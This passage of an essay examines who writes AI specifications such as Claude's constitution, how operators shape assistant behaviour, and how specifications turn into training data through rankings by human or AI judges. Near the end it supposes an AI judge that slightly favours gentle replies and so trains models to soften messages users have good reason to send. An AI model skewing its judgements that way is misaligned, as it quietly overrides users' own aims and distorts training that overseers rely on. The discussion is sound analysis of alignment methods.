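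For now, companies write their own specifications. Amanda Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution, and a few colleagues made large contributions. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and expects to consult experts in fields such as law, theology and psychology on future versions. Experts may know a lot about what helps people, but Anthropic chooses them and can ignore them, so consulting them does not give users a vote. In Coyne's terms, a model trained on the document mainly extends the designers' judgement.

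Businesses that build products on Claude also influence what it does for users. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, which Claude should generally follow even if a user asks about them. If Marcus asked his bank's assistant for help with the message, it might refuse because of the bank's instructions, regardless of what would be good for him.

The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, wants Anthropic to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say so publicly if it overrules either. This would make the process more open but would not involve the people who use Claude. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, goes further in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Speaking for himself, he imagines that such documents could one day go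 through official democratic processes as well as informal public scrutiny.

A company that trained only on preference labels would also face this difficulty, because it would still choose the annotators and write their instructions. A published specification at least lets outsiders see the standard and object to it. For example, someone who thinks Anthropic gives users too much or too little freedom can point to the passage they disagree with.

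### Comparisons come back in training

A written specification doesn't change a model until the developer turns it into training data. Anthropic says that Claude uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Edelman and colleagues suggest that human or AI annotators could use the values from a moral graph to select responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect models to learn the norms of good assistance partly from human judgements. So under all three approaches, a person or a model may still have to decide which answer is better.

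Unlike a user giving a thumbs-up, the judge in such a comparison applies a standard instead of reporting what it liked, which protects against some mistakes. A reply that calls Ellen selfish and Marcus a saint might please Marcus, but it should rank low under a rule against flattery. When two replies are both honest and one tries harder to change his mind, the constitution requires only "appropriate weight" on his long-term flourishing, so the judge has to decide how much weight that is. Wang notes that training on a constitution settles such trade-offs when the developer builds the reward model, which again gives each answer a single score.

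Using one AI judge may also make errors more systematic, because no other judges' opposite errors can partly cancel its own. If the judge slightly favours gentle replies, it will probably do so across thousands of rankings, and models trained on those rankings may learn to soften messages that users have good reason to send.

Developers could look for this error by asking users. A month after the conversation, Marcus could say whether he sent the message and whether he is glad of the help he got. His answer would still be a preference, but he would have lived with the consequences. It would test Anthropic's standard of what people endorse on reflection more directly than another AI ranking could. He might still defend a message that ended his contact with Ellen, and developers would have no rating from her.
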